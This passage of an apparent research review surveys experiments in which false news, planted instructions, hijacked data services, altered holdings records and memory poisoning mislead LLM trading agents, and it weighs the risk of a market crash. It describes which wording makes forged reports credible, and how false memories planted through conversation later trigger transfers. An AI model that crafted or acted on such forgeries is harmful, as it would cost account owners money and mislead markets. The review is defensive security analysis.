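A is the attack text, t is the stock, μ is the agent's trading mode, and R is the number of runs. As before, m is the market data and x is the news. The bracket equals 1 for each run whose action or number of shares differs from the baseline decision π₀.

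As a null control, the researchers ran the agent ten times on each stock without any attack text, and its decision did not change in any of the 150 runs. Random variation therefore does not explain the results. The researchers acknowledge that this control does not show how a harmless extra headline would affect the decision.

False information changed the decision in 62% of runs, compared with 14% for planted instructions. Invented events, such as a chief executive's arrest, changed it most often, in 79% of runs. The rate was 65% for fake panels of technical indicators, 62% for claims that several sources agreed, 53% for selective evidence, and 51% for vague talk of changing sentiment.

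The rate for false information (62%) is 4.5 times the rate for instructions (14%), but the instructions include attacks designed to misuse the agent's tools, and this agent has no tools. Excluding those attacks raises the rate for instructions to 16% and reduces the gap to 3.8-fold, which is the fairer comparison. A smaller problem is that the selective-evidence texts, which are counted as false information, also contain an instruction: they tell the agent to consider only the evidence they list. Removing them raises the rate for false information slightly, to 64%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on how one classifies them.

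Neither group of texts was optimised. A better-written instruction might succeed more often, so the 14% applies to some familiar wordings and is not an upper limit on what prompt injection can do to a trading agent. Even so, for anyone choosing a model, a good score on a test of planted instructions is weak evidence of how the model will treat false news.

### Planned actions and cautious settings

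The attack's success depended heavily on the agent's original plan, which was to hold (make no trade) on ten of the stocks and buy the other five. Fake indicator panels changed 91% of the decisions to hold but only 12% of the decisions to buy. Wang and Saxena explain that the agent's real indicators already supported the purchases, so the fake ones could not contradict them. Measuring success by changed decisions probably also accounts for much of the gap, because they describe the fake panels as favourable to the stock, which would give the agent no reason to change a decision to buy.

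The same scoring makes an agent that already owns the stock appear unaffected by attacks. They changed none of its decisions because it was going to sell anyway. The scoring also helps explain why good news changed more decisions than bad news in every matched pair of events, since an agent that owns no shares often cannot act on bad news. A false report of strong earnings changed 71% of decisions, while one of weak earnings changed 22%.

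When a false report of a specific event changed a decision, the new action was in the direction the attacker intended in 87% of cases. In most of the other cases, the model cancelled a planned purchase after bad news, which might also suit an attacker hoping for a lower price. Vague stories about sentiment gave the attacker much less control, with 52% of changes in the intended direction.

Telling the agent to be cautious helped in some situations. On a smaller set of five stocks, attacks succeeded 70% of the time in the aggressive mode, 55% in the medium mode and 28% in the conservative mode, which allows a trade only when the agent is highly confident. The conservative mode reduced the rate to zero for the three stocks the agent planned to hold, but the rate for the two it planned to buy was 70%, the same as in the medium mode. Caution seems to stop false news from starting a trade but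 not from cancelling a planned one.

### The wording of a false report

Two false reports, one of a chief executive's arrest and one of a finance chief's resignation over inflated revenue, changed the decision on all 15 stocks in every run. Repeated runs on one stock are not independent, so Wang and Saxena treat the 15 stocks as the sample. Success on all 15 is consistent with a true rate between 78% and 100%.

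Small changes in wording could stop the arrest report from working. Removing its named source or its signs of urgency lowered success from 100% to 0%, although the claim stayed the same. Wording that called a report unconfirmed reduced success by 60% to 80%. The agent apparently responded to the usual features of a credible report, which a forger can easily copy. The evidence is more limited than the paper's abstract suggests, because the researchers tested each report's variants on a single stock, with five runs per variant. They also cite a study of forecasting models in which the claimed publisher made no difference, so the effect may be specific to trading agents.

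The agent's decisions depended on which company a report was about. A false report about a different company changed the decision in only 7% of runs, and never did so for four of the six stocks tested. Most of the changes involved Nvidia, perhaps because news about another large technology company can reasonably affect a chipmaker. This result partly fills the gap left by the null control, since it shows that an extra alarming item does not by itself change a decision.

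This check protects less than it may seem to. The arrest and resignation reports worked every time, both when they named no company and when the researchers added the company's ticker. An attacker who wants to affect many stocks has to write a separate post for each, but that takes little effort.

Adding more ordinary news didn't help either. The researchers surrounded a false report with up to 240 other headlines on three stocks, and the attack succeeded in every run. However, those headlines were general market commentary, and none contradicted the report.

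### Larger models and the effect of a label

Wang and Saxena repeated five of their strongest attacks on larger OpenAI models, with five stocks and three runs per combination. GPT-4o-mini changed its decision in 65% of runs, GPT-4o in 44% and GPT-5 in 45%.

GPT-4o rejected the fake indicators and the fake agreement between sources every time, presumably because they conflicted with the market data in its prompt. It accepted the invented events in 93% of runs, since nothing in the prompt could disprove them. GPT-5 accepted the invented events in 43% of runs and ignored the false arrest report on the two stocks where it had no position, but the fake indicators changed its decision in 60% of runs. Some of those changes may be ordinary variation, because GPT-5 does not allow the setting that kept GPT-4o-mini's answers nearly constant in the null control, and its baseline was only three clean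 runs per stock.

The researchers also compared models from three companies, using three stocks and the 12 false reports that had worked best on GPT-4o-mini. They presented each report in a labelled version, which came at the end of the news under a heading that marked it as adversarial, and in a blended version, which came first and looked like any other headline.

| Model | Decisions changed, labelled | Decisions changed, blended |
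|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Claude looked immune in the labelled test because the heading warned it about the item it was supposed to judge. A real attacker would not supply that warning, so 46% is the more useful figure. The blended report also moved to the top of the news, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of position from that of the label. The main tests used labels too, so Wang and Saxena consider the 62% result an underestimate. That is plausible for GPT-4o-mini, whose rate nearly doubled without the label.

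Better models seem to resist planted instructions better. Microsoft found that prompt injection worked on smaller models, including GPT-4o, in its simulated marketplace, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune. The marketplace and the trading test differ too much for a direct comparison, but a model from the same family as Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed almost half its trades in response to false news. Progress against planted instructions may therefore not carry over to false facts.

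None of these tests covers the strongest models on sale in late 2026. Wang and Saxena chose cheap models for their speed, but their agent makes only one decision a day, using daily prices. An investor who trades that slowly would have time to use a stronger model, which might get better results.

### Edited news about bitcoin

A third study, *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), reports a much lower success rate against an attacker with more access. Its system makes small changes to real news, such as reversing a trend, altering a number or substituting a different cause, and keeps the edited items that stay close to the original and are hard to detect as false. It records which changes affected the trading agent and uses those more often. It can also write to the agent's instructions to induce a bias such as overconfidence, which no one could do by posting on a news site.

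The researchers added edited news every day for 60 days of bitcoin trading in March and April 2023. The agent's decision differed from that of a clean run on 16 of the 60 days (26.67%). Without access to the agent's instructions, they changed its decision on 14 days (23.33%). The best of three rival methods changed it on 13 days, only one to three fewer.

The 26.67% and 62% figures come from different kinds of tests, so they do not show that the bitcoin agent was safer or that plain false reports are more than twice as effective as edited ones. Wang and Saxena put the false item directly in front of their agent and often invented dramatic events. The agent in the bitcoin study searched a collection of news, so it might not retrieve a given edited item, and the edits were deliberately subtle. The bitcoin agent also had a memory, so one changed decision could lead to others, whereas Wang and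 Saxena started each run afresh. The studies also count results differently, because Liu and colleagues compare only the action and ignore the number of shares.

### Why a changed decision may not lose money

A false report changes how many shares an agent holds, and the market determines whether that helps or hurts. Ignoring trading costs, the effect on the owner is:

change in profit = (shares held after the attack − shares held without it) × later change in price

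Suppose false good news makes an agent buy 160 shares at $100 when it would otherwise have held none. The attacker caused the purchase but does not control the price afterwards. The owner gains $320 if the price then rises by 2% and loses $320 if it falls by 2%.

In Wang and Saxena's main test, the agent owned no shares, and its instructions described selling only as a way to close a position. When bad news changed its answer from "hold" to "sell", the change may not have produced a trade unless the broker treated the order as a short sale. The arrest report's perfect score includes ten stocks for which the agent's original answer was "hold".

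To measure the financial effect, Wang and Saxena ran a two-month backtest on six stocks, giving the agent $10,000 and the ability to borrow $10,000 more. A single piece of false news left the owner slightly better off on average, by $30 when the news was good and $125 when it was bad. An attack typically committed about $16,000 to the stock, so an ordinary 1% price movement would be worth $160, more than either average. The extra trading cost was even smaller, an estimated $20 or less. A single forced trade therefore matters little on average, but it can still be costly for an unlucky owner.

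Repeating the attack every day had a larger effect. False good news increased the final value of the account by $1,309 on average, because the agent kept buying, which was profitable for most of the six stocks. Much of that average came from Micron, where the gain was $4,904; the median gain was $746. False bad news reduced the final value by $309 on average because it kept the agent out of rising stocks. In a falling market, false good news would probably have reduced the account's value and false bad news would probably have increased it.

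The attack increased risk even for owners who gained from it. Under daily good news, the account's largest fall from its peak was 7.9 percentage points deeper on average than without the attack. On Apple it was 15.4 points deeper, and the owner also lost $698. The agent was taking risks that its owner had not chosen, and gains over two months do not show that those risks were sensible.

The bitcoin results follow a similar pattern. In Liu and colleagues' test, the clean agent returned 23.50%, and the agent under their strongest attack returned 22.27%. They cite the fall as supporting evidence of harm, while noting that returns are sensitive to individual trades. But the three weaker attacks raised the return to between 40% and 53%, so it is hard to attribute a fall of about one percentage point to the strongest attack.

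The large average loss that Rizvani and colleagues found from one day of altered headlines is difficult to reconcile with these results. The difference may be partly because their program made money from news in the clean run, so altered headlines could reduce that profit. Their simulation also ran for longer, and one day's headlines could influence a week of trading. Wang and Saxena's test is too small to settle the matter, since a test of six stocks over two months could easily miss an average loss of 3%. Backtests in both rising and falling markets, with harmless edits for comparison, would give a better answer.

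None of these studies measured an attacker's profit. To profit, an attacker would need money and a brokerage account, and would have to trade before the price moved. Manipulating one $20,000 account would yield a tiny gain, so whether an attack is financially worthwhile depends on how many agents react to the same post.

### News that contradicts the forgery

In these tests, little accurate news contradicted the false reports. Rizvani and colleagues altered every headline about a company on the chosen day. Wang and Saxena added many other headlines but no company statement denying the arrest, and they leave that test to future work. The results therefore apply best to the first minutes after a false post, before anyone has replied. They apply less well to the two-month campaign, during which the company would have had weeks to deny the arrest.

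A denial may come too late to prevent a loss. An agent that sells within seconds will have traded before the denial appears, and it may then buy the shares back at a higher price. A forger could also publish a false denial of a true report. Researchers could test how timing matters by adding a genuine denial after one minute, ten minutes or an hour and recording the first trade and any reversal. That would require prices by the minute, but these backtests use daily data.

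## Experiments on trading systems with several agents, tools and memory

Most of the tests described so far gave false news to a single model that made the whole decision. Many academic designs instead divide the work among several agents, each a language model with its own instructions. One reads the news, another studies prices, and a third decides what to buy. Some designs also give the agents tools for fetching data and a memory of earlier trades.

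Dividing the work among several agents might stop a false report, since an agent that looks only at prices never reads it. It might also help the report spread, because the next agent receives it as another agent's finding rather than as a post from an unknown source. Few systems check the source. Wang and Saxena's *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reviewed 15 academic trading systems and found none that both verified where a news item came from and compared it with other outlets.

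### False news in a simulated trading firm

In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) organised their system like a trading firm. Four analyst agents report on social media, news, company fundamentals and market prices. Two more agents debate the reports, one arguing for the asset and one against it. A trader then proposes to buy, sell or hold, and a risk manager makes the final decision.

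The test covered Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, Tesla and bitcoin on the 61 trading days of the first quarter of 2026, or 305 asset-days (one asset on one day). All the agents used OpenAI models whose training data ended before that quarter, so the models could not have learned that quarter's price movements in training.

The study considers two attackers. One can only publish news or social-media posts that the analysts will read. The other can rewrite the instructions of an agent inside the system, which requires an insider or a break-in. An attack succeeds only if it changes the decision to the one the attacker wanted, so days when the system would have made that decision anyway don't count. This is stricter than Wang and Saxena's measure, which counts any change in the decision.

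The outside attacker first controlled 10% of the items that an analyst read. False news articles succeeded on 22% of days when the attacker wanted a sale and 19% when it wanted a purchase. Social-media posts with planted instructions succeeded on 30% and 24% of days, respectively. Wang and Saxena had found false reports far more effective than planted instructions, but the two attacks here went to different analysts, and the differences between them were within the range of chance. The false articles also kept the numerical sentiment scores of the genuine articles they replaced, so an analyst could see a dramatic headline beside a mild score, which may have weakened the attack.

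More contamination helped the attacker surprisingly little. When the aim was a purchase, false articles succeeded on 19.1% of days at 10% contamination, 28.4% at 40% and 30.6% at 80%. The increase from 40% to 80% amounts to four more days out of 183, which is less than the typical difference between repeated runs of the same attack. The success rate of planted instructions did not rise steadily with contamination. Results also varied widely between assets. At 80% contamination, false articles succeeded on 13% of days for Tesla and 52% for Nvidia.

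Even an attacker who wrote most of the news failed on more than two-thirds of the days, presumably because the other analysts still had real prices and posts. But an attacker who controls the last agent in the chain, which makes the final decision, defeats every earlier check.

Some of the attacks' apparent successes may have been ordinary variation between runs. Na and colleagues repeated the attacked runs but not the clean ones, so nobody knows how often the decision would have changed to the attacker's choice without an attack.

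### One corrupted vote among three

Na and colleagues also tested a simpler system with three analysts, covering the market, social media and news. They compared four ways of combining the analysts' views, including a majority vote.

Suppose an attacker wants the system to buy and controls the news analyst's vote. If the market and social-media analysts both vote to hold, the system still holds. If one votes to buy and the other to hold, the news analyst's vote decides, so the attacker can make the system buy even when an honest news analyst would have voted to hold. An attacker who controls two of the three votes can decide the outcome however the third analyst votes.

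The results with GPT-4.1 fit this arithmetic closely. False news in one channel produced a purchase on 44.2% of days, and on 44.6% of days at least one honest analyst was already voting to buy. When the attacker wanted a sale, the same kind of attack succeeded on only 0.7% of days. Honest analysts rarely agreed on selling (the clean system sold once in 305 decisions), so there were presumably almost no honest sell votes for the corrupted vote to add to.

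Corrupting two channels raised the success rate for forcing a purchase to 68.7%. The rate stayed below 100% because an analyst that reads false material does not always vote as the attacker wants. The hand calculation assumes that it always does, so the calculation overstates what an attacker can do by publishing text.

A three-member vote therefore offers little protection when the honest members often disagree. Anyone considering such a system could measure how often this happens before any attack by running the system on ordinary news and counting the days on which changing one vote would change the result.

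### The disagreement over aggregators

Wang and Saxena sent their five kinds of false information through three layouts of agents, using eight stocks. In the chain, a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, who reports to a trader. In the star, three analysts report to an aggregator, which passes a summary to the trader. In the debate, three analysts exchange views over two rounds and the trader reads the whole record.

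Compared with the single agent's clean decisions, attacks changed the decision in 75% of runs with one agent, 28% with the chain, 9% with the star and 74% with the debate. Compared with each layout's own clean decisions, the rates were 31% for the chain, 10% for the star and 84% for the debate, so the three layouts ranked the same either way.

The false story appeared in the output of at least one intermediate agent in every run, including those where the attack failed. In the star setup, the trader received a hedged summary and usually declined to act on it. In the debate setup, the trader saw three analysts agree, but their agreement was poor evidence because all three had read the same forged story.

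Na and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Their central layout, in which three analysts report to one decision agent, had the highest average success rate of their four layouts. The two tests differ in several ways:

| | Na and colleagues, central layout | Wang and Saxena, star |
|---|---|---|
| Route to a decision | Three analysts, then one decision agent | Three analysts, then an aggregator, then a trader |
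| Where the attack enters | One analyst's sources or instructions | A news feed that all three analysts read |
| What counts as success | The decision becomes the one the attacker wanted | The action changes in any direction |
| Sample | Five assets over 61 days | Eight stocks on one day |

The entry point and the success measure cannot explain why the star did better, because both should have made Wang and Saxena's aggregator look worse. Their false item reached all three analysts, and they counted any change of action as a successful attack.

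Much of the conflict disappears when the two kinds of attacker are considered separately. The central layout's worst results in Na and colleagues' study came from rewriting the market analyst's instructions, which nobody can do by posting. Against an outsider attacking through news and posts, the central layout came second best of four. The four GPT-4.1 results for these attacks average 12% for a layout in which the analysts revise their reports after reading one another's, 21% for the central layout, 24% for the vote and 26% for the chain.

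The rest of the gap probably comes from the star's extra step. Na and colleagues' aggregator makes the decision itself, while Wang and Saxena's only writes a summary for a trader that can ignore it. A trader that ignores most summaries would also score well on this test. Without an attack, the star traded on one of the eight stocks, the same as the single agent, but one trade is too few to tell good judgement from passivity. Testing the star on genuine reports of an arrest or takeover would help to distinguish the two.

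The choice of model may matter as much as the layout. When Na and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, the layout with revised reports went from the best average against outside attacks to the worst, at 54%. A colleague's report can evidently correct an analyst or mislead it. With both models, all four team layouts still did better than a single agent. Across all the attacks meant to trigger a purchase, the attacks succeeded on 70% of days against the single GPT-4.1 agent and on 29% to 48% of days against the team layouts.

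### Changed decisions and money lost

Na and colleagues also measured how much money a changed decision cost. They took the firm's decisions for the quarter without any attack, replaced one day's decision with the one made under attack, and reran the backtest with $100,000.

| Attack | Decisions changed | Average effect per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| One debater argues for the attacker's choice | 48% | −$60 |
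| Attacker overrides the risk manager | 97% | −$43 |
| Planted instructions in posts | 27% | −$30 |
| False news articles | 21% | +$4 |
| Trader's goal reversed | 16% | +$40 |

Overriding the risk manager changed twice as many decisions as biasing the debate but lost the simulated account less money on average. The account holds either the asset or cash, so a buy order does nothing if it already holds the asset. For the first four attacks, the median successful attempt lost nothing. Reversing the trader's goal made money on average, but only because of a few large gains, and the median successful attempt lost $85.

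All of these averages are below 0.1% of the account, so their ranking could easily be due to chance. They are better evidence that an attack can succeed often without causing a large loss than of which attack costs the most.

A sustained attack had larger effects. Without one, the voting system beat buying and holding each asset by 12.3 percentage points over the quarter. Daily false news that favoured buying cut this lead to 0.3 points, and cut the central layout's lead from 5.4 points to 1.4. An account that can hold only the asset or cash can beat buying and holding only by holding cash while the price falls, so the false news presumably pushed the voting system into falling assets that it would otherwise have avoided.

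### A month of hostile posts about Apple

*Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026) traces false posts through each layer of a trading system with several agents. The system has analysts for social media, news and fundamentals, a coordinator that combines their reports, a risk controller and an agent that places orders. It used GPT-4o-mini and traded Apple shares from 1 November to 1 December 2021.

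The attacker could only add social-media posts. Sua and colleagues did not test whether such posts would get past a platform's or a trader's filters. Instead, they set the share of false posts in what the analyst read at between 15% and 75%. Reaching the upper end would be hard for a company as widely discussed as Apple, though probably easier for a small one.

To see how far the posts influenced each layer, they calculated a belief shift. For a single stock it is:

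belief shift = average over all days of (forecast under attack − forecast without attack)

A negative value means that the agent became more pessimistic. With uniformly hostile posts, the social-media analyst shifted by −0.78 at 15% contamination and −1.41 at 75%. The coordinator shifted about half as much (−0.41 and −0.59) because it also had two honest reports.

The losses did not closely follow these beliefs. At 15% contamination, the coordinator's beliefs had already shifted most of the way, but the return fell by only 0.6 percentage points. At 30%, the shift was a third larger and the loss was five times as large. Posts with a random mixture of good and bad news made the GPT-4o-mini coordinator more optimistic and a Qwen coordinator more pessimistic, yet returns rose slightly with both.

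Sua and colleagues then tested other layouts with the same hostile posts. The table shows the change in the month's return, in percentage points, for three proportions of false posts.

| Layout | 15% | 45% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent reads everything | −5.2 | −5.7 | −5.4 |
| Three analysts, one coordinator | −0.6 | −3.6 | −4.4 |
| Three analysts, two coordinators | −0.3 | −2.2 | −1.4 |
| One coordinator looks for good news, one for bad | −0.5 | −0.1 | −1.3 |
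| Three coordinators with overlapping tasks | +0.1 | −1.1 | −0.8 |

The single agent lost almost as much at 15% contamination as at 75%. The last two layouts, which Sua and colleagues designed as defences, lost little at any contamination level. Repeating the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model than those in Na and colleagues' study, produced a similar ranking.

This is good evidence that separate sources can reduce the effect of false information, but the attacker did not manipulate the news or the fundamentals. Someone who could also place false news articles would leave the coordinators with only one uncompromised report out of three. The test also covers only Apple's stock, in a month when its price rose, so pessimistic trading reduced returns.

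Sua and colleagues also report the Sharpe ratio, which divides return by its volatility, but they warn that it is unreliable over short periods. They calculated annual figures from a single month, and in one case the ratio improved by 5.5 under attack even though the return was slightly lower, so the plain returns are easier to trust.

### Hijacked tools and altered records

An attacker with access to the trading system can do more than publish posts. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of trading agents. The adaptive agent chooses its own tools and steps, while the procedural agent follows a fixed sequence. Each had $5,000 to trade about 100 stocks from the Nasdaq-100 in a backtest covering one October, without trading fees.

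Yan and colleagues' news attack is the closest to an outsider's, but it replaced the news and posts about selected stocks with a coordinated false story, which most people could not do by publishing. The adaptive agent earned 7.8% without news, 11.6% with real news and 5.3% with the false story. The procedural agent earned 5.8% with the false story, and they conclude that its fixed steps partly protected it. This is doubtful, because they give no result for this agent with real news, and its clean return in their other tests was only about 1%. If those runs are comparable, the agent earned more with false news than with no news, which is weak evidence of resistance.

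In another test, the attacker ran a false data service between the adaptive agent and its sources. The agent used MCP, a connection standard that several brokers offer, and did not verify who was supplying the data. The service worked normally until a set date, then reported that Microsoft and Apple had fallen by about 60%. The agent spent 78% of its cash on the two stocks. The next day the service reported a recovery, and the agent sold everything to secure a profit that existed only in the false data. On the third day it made no trade because it wrongly counted Apple shares among its holdings. In a real market, the broker would have filled the first orders at the true price, so the agent would not have bought at a discount.

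The remaining attacks altered the agent's instructions or its knowledge of its own account:

| What the attacker altered | Adaptive agent's return | Procedural agent's return |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.8% | 0.9% to 1.0% |
| Instructions for making decisions | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Stored records of past trades | 1.9% | −0.2% |
| Current holdings, as the agent sees them | 9.8% | −61.0% |

Yan and colleagues call the first of these attacks prompt injection, but they rewrote the operator's own instructions, so their result is not comparable with results from attacks that plant instructions in a post. The altered instructions raised the adaptive agent's number of trades from 47 to 391 and at one point led it to put nearly all its money into one stock.

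The 61% loss occurred because the procedural agent was falsely shown a holding that never changed, however much it sold, so it kept selling. The system allowed short selling, so the agent built up a growing bet against a rising stock. The adaptive agent was falsely told that it owned none of a stock, so it kept buying. It earned more than it had without the attack, but only because the price rose, and its risk also increased.

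A separate file kept the correct record of trades throughout this test, so comparing the agent's view with that file would have exposed the attack. An outsider with only a social-media account could not have carried out the attack. The result therefore supports reconciling an agent's holdings with the broker's records, but it is weak evidence about the danger of fake news.

Each figure in the table comes from a single month, and Yan and colleagues report no range of results across repeated runs. The 61% loss is far too large to be ordinary variation, but ordinary variation could easily explain the procedural agent's fall from 0.9% to 0.6%.

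### False memories in crypto agents

Memory can give an outsider some of the power that Yan and colleagues assumed an attacker would have. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025) describes attacks on ElizaOS, software for building agents that handle cryptocurrency. ElizaOS stores an agent's successful transactions and shows them to the model with each new request. An attacker who inserts a false record can make a later request for a similar transfer look routine.

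An attacker with access to the memory database can insert the record directly. Without that access, an attacker can do it just by conversing with the agent, sending text that imitates the format of its stored history. The agent saves this text with the rest of the conversation. The false history can be placed among harmless messages, and in one example the agent answered only the harmless question at the end.

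Text planted in a conversation on Discord, a chat service, could affect a different user who dealt with the same agent on X. *Context manipulation attacks* (2025) explains that the agent automatically retrieves a shared conversation history when it deals with other users. Agent-E, a web-browsing agent, starts each session independently of earlier ones, so a false record from one session can't carry over to the next in this way.

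An attacker can plant a false memory that affects the agent later, whereas a false headline has to work when the agent reads it. By the time the agent transfers money, the attacker may have left the conversation, and the victim's own messages contain nothing suspicious. An operator investigating the transfer would have to search the agent's stored history, including conversations with other people. Security tests that start each run afresh, as Wang and Saxena's main tests do, cannot detect text that causes harm in a later session.

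## What one false report could do to a whole market

The attacks described so far each affected one account, and most of the losses were small. But a false report on a public feed can reach thousands of accounts, and if their agents all place the same order, those orders may move the price. No crash caused by language-model traders is on record, so the closest evidence comes from two older hoaxes.

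### Emulex and the Associated Press

In August 2000 Mark Jakob, aged 23, used an alias to send a fake Emulex press release to Internet Wire, a distributor where he had recently worked. The release claimed that the chief executive of Emulex, a Californian technology company, had resigned, that the company would restate its earnings and that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, was investigating it. Internet Wire published the release. Emulex temporarily lost $2.2 billion of market value in 16 minutes, according to the complaint the SEC (2000) filed six days later. Investors who traded on the news lost millions of dollars. A judge sentenced Jakob to 44 months in prison (SEC, *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced*, 2001).

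On 23 April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by 0.93% and recovered within minutes. According to International Business Times, Reuters multiplied that percentage by the index's total value of about $14.6 trillion to get a loss of $136.5 billion. This is a loss on paper that includes shares nobody sold. Only people who traded during those minutes gained or lost money.

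Nobody has established how much of the fall came from computers reading the tweet. The trader Joe Saluzzi told Zarroli (2013), in *Fake Tweet Causes Financial Markets To Drop*, that such speed almost certainly came from computer trading, and some programs could already read tweets. But a Thomson Reuters executive whose unit sold machine-readable news told the Press Herald that its feeds left Twitter out. Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, pointed out in Gandel's (2013) *Tweet Retreat* that high-frequency traders did not react for 15 seconds, although their programs usually respond within milliseconds. He concluded that people probably sold first and that programs which follow the market then joined in.

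The delay fits his account but doesn't prove it, since a program that waited for a second report would also have been slow. Hunsader added that 20% of trading volume disappeared within 20 seconds. He presumably meant standing offers to buy and sell, because the number of shares traded rose during the fall. If so, many traders withdrew their offers just when the sellers needed buyers.

Both hoaxes came through channels that investors trusted. The same claims from an unknown account would probably not have moved either price. These cases are therefore weaker evidence of what an attacker could do by posting from an unknown account, unless agents trust such an account as much as they trust the Associated Press.

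### The case for a larger crash

Wang and Saxena argue that trading agents could give an unknown account that power. Human traders disagree about a story, and their disagreement means that someone is usually willing to buy when others want to sell. Agents built on a few similar models might not disagree. For one post to cause a crash in this way, five things have to be true together:

- Many agents read the post.
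- Most of them respond with the same trade.
- Their orders reach the market within seconds of one another.
- Too few other traders will take the opposite side.
- No trading halt or person stops the orders in time.

### Whether agents would make the same trade

Wang and Saxena describe thousands of agents reading the same feeds but give no count, and they note that people with a profitable agent keep it private. Many agents may never read a given post, because their owners chose other sources or gave them rules that use only prices.

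There is better evidence that models which read the same text make similar mistakes. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* cites a study in which ten forecasting models in a prediction market were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. The usual formula for such a figure is:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If the study used this formula, ρ was about 0.68, and even an unlimited number of such models would be equivalent to only about 1.5 independent forecasters. Adding agents would then increase the number of orders with almost no gain in independent judgement.

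Stronger models may make this worse. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes simulations in which language-model agents replaced conventional trading programs. Leading models tended to behave alike in ways that failed to correct wrong prices, and more capable models behaved more alike. How well prices returned to their true level depended largely on how aggressively each model traded when it estimated that a price was wrong.

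In another experiment, *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders (2025)*, models relied more on a share's fundamental value than people do and did not produce the large bubbles that human traders do. This seems more reassuring, but the models' behaviour also varied less than people's, and the argument for a crash depends on that similarity. Attention to fundamentals protects a trader only when the information about them is true, and a false report of inflated revenue changes what a careful trader thinks the company is worth. Agents can also move together without copying one another, because each can reason separately from the same false statement.

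A stronger reply is that agents have different instructions. Wang and Saxena say that agents' standing instructions differ only "at the margin", but their own agent was much harder to mislead in its conservative mode. Agents' holdings also differ, and agents that don't hold a stock often cannot act on bad news about it. A mixed population would therefore react less uniformly than 10,000 copies of one test agent. How mixed the real population is depends partly on whether customers write their own instructions or reuse a broker's examples.

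### Whether the orders would arrive together

Suppose 10,000 agents each check the news once an hour, at evenly spread times, and someone corrects a false post three minutes after it appears. Only 500 agents would read the post before the correction. If a service sent it to every agent immediately, all 10,000 could act on it.

Wang and Saxena's backtest cannot show which of these is closer to the truth, because their agent decides once a day and its orders are filled at the next market opening. Agents that decide daily could still trade at the same time if their owners all had them trade at the opening, but a hoax published overnight would leave hours for someone to deny it first.

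Some agents could sell without reading the false report, because falling prices would automatically trigger their stop-loss orders. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, lists simultaneous stop-losses as one way similar agents could make prices more volatile. Correcting the report would not reverse those sales.

### What $160 million of orders would do

In Wang and Saxena's backtest, false good news led an agent to buy about $16,000 of a stock, and half of its buying power was borrowed. If 10,000 such agents did the same, they would place about $160 million of orders.

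Very roughly $10 billion of Apple shares traded each day in 2025, and $160 million is 1.6% of that. By a common rule of thumb, an order moves the price by the stock's usual daily movement multiplied by the square root of the order's share of daily volume. If Apple's usual daily movement is 2%, orders worth $160 million would move its price by about 0.25%. The rule applies to orders spread over hours, and the same orders placed within ten seconds would move the price further.

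By contrast, trading in a small company such as Escalade, an American maker of sporting goods, usually totals less than roughly $1 million a day. The agents' orders would equal more than 160 days of trading, and brokers could not fill most of them near the last price.

Wang and Saxena also estimate how far the orders themselves would worsen the price that the agents pay. They use Kyle's λ, a measure of how much a price moves for each unit of net buying or selling:

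change in price = λ × net orders

The paper estimates a cost of $5 to $20 for one agent in a thinly traded stock. Multiplying $10 by 10,000 agents gives only $100,000, but this ignores how each order raises the price for the next, as the paper acknowledges. Adding up the price movements is no more realistic. A $10 cost on a $16,000 order is a price movement of about 0.06%, and 10,000 such movements added together would raise the price by more than 600%. Existing shareholders would have sold to the agents long before the price rose that far.

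The $16,000 figure is based on buy orders. A false arrest report might produce far fewer orders, because it would prompt agents to sell, and only those that hold the stock could do so. The figure therefore fits a sudden rise, followed by a fall when the truth comes out, better than it fits a repeat of the 2013 crash.

Modest changes in the assumptions also change the total greatly. Each row below keeps the assumptions in the rows above it.

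| Assumption | Forced buying |
|---|---|
| All 10,000 agents buy, using borrowed money | $160 million |
| Half of them ignore the report | $80 million |
| None of them can borrow | $40 million |
| One in 20 reads the report before the correction | $2 million |

These assumptions are plausible. Interactive Brokers' planned autonomous service, for example, would not allow borrowing, and on some models the decision did not change in about half of the trials. The total could be much larger, because with a million agents every row would be 100 times as large. Nobody knows the number of agents, their account sizes or their timing well enough to turn the sum into a forecast.

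An attacker might not need to cause a crash. Wang and Saxena point out that a post late in the trading day could shift the closing price, which funds use to value their holdings and which determines the payout on some derivatives. If the denial came ten minutes after the close, the share price could recover the next morning, but those payments and valuations might already be based on the false price.

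### Halts and traders who correct mistakes

American exchanges pause trading in a stock for five minutes when its price stays outside a set band, and they stop the whole market when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. The single-stock pause would probably interrupt a repeat of the Emulex hoax, in which the shares lost more than half their value. The 2013 fall was less than 1%, far below the market-wide limit. Halts therefore limit very large falls but allow the short, sharp movements that a false report seems more likely to cause.

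Circuit breakers also cover only some markets. In *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, Tobias Adrian (2026) of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) writes that fast, automated trading could spread to assets that trade less often. He warns that circuit breakers and kill switches may work less well there, especially where trading is split between many venues. Even in shares, a pause helps only if someone uses the time to check the story. An agent that still has the false report in its feed may place the same order when trading resumes.

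Traders who know that bad news is false can help correct the price, and profit, by buying from frightened sellers and waiting for the recovery. That probably explains much of the rebound in 2013, when the Associated Press and the White House quickly denied the report, as KQED (2013) describes. A small company may take longer to respond, and few traders may know enough about it to bet against the story.

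This protection also depends on who is trading. If language-model agents replace the traders who now correct mistakes, and behave as they did in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, fewer traders will buy when others sell on a false report. The danger would then come from the agents that don't buy at the false price as well as from those that sell.

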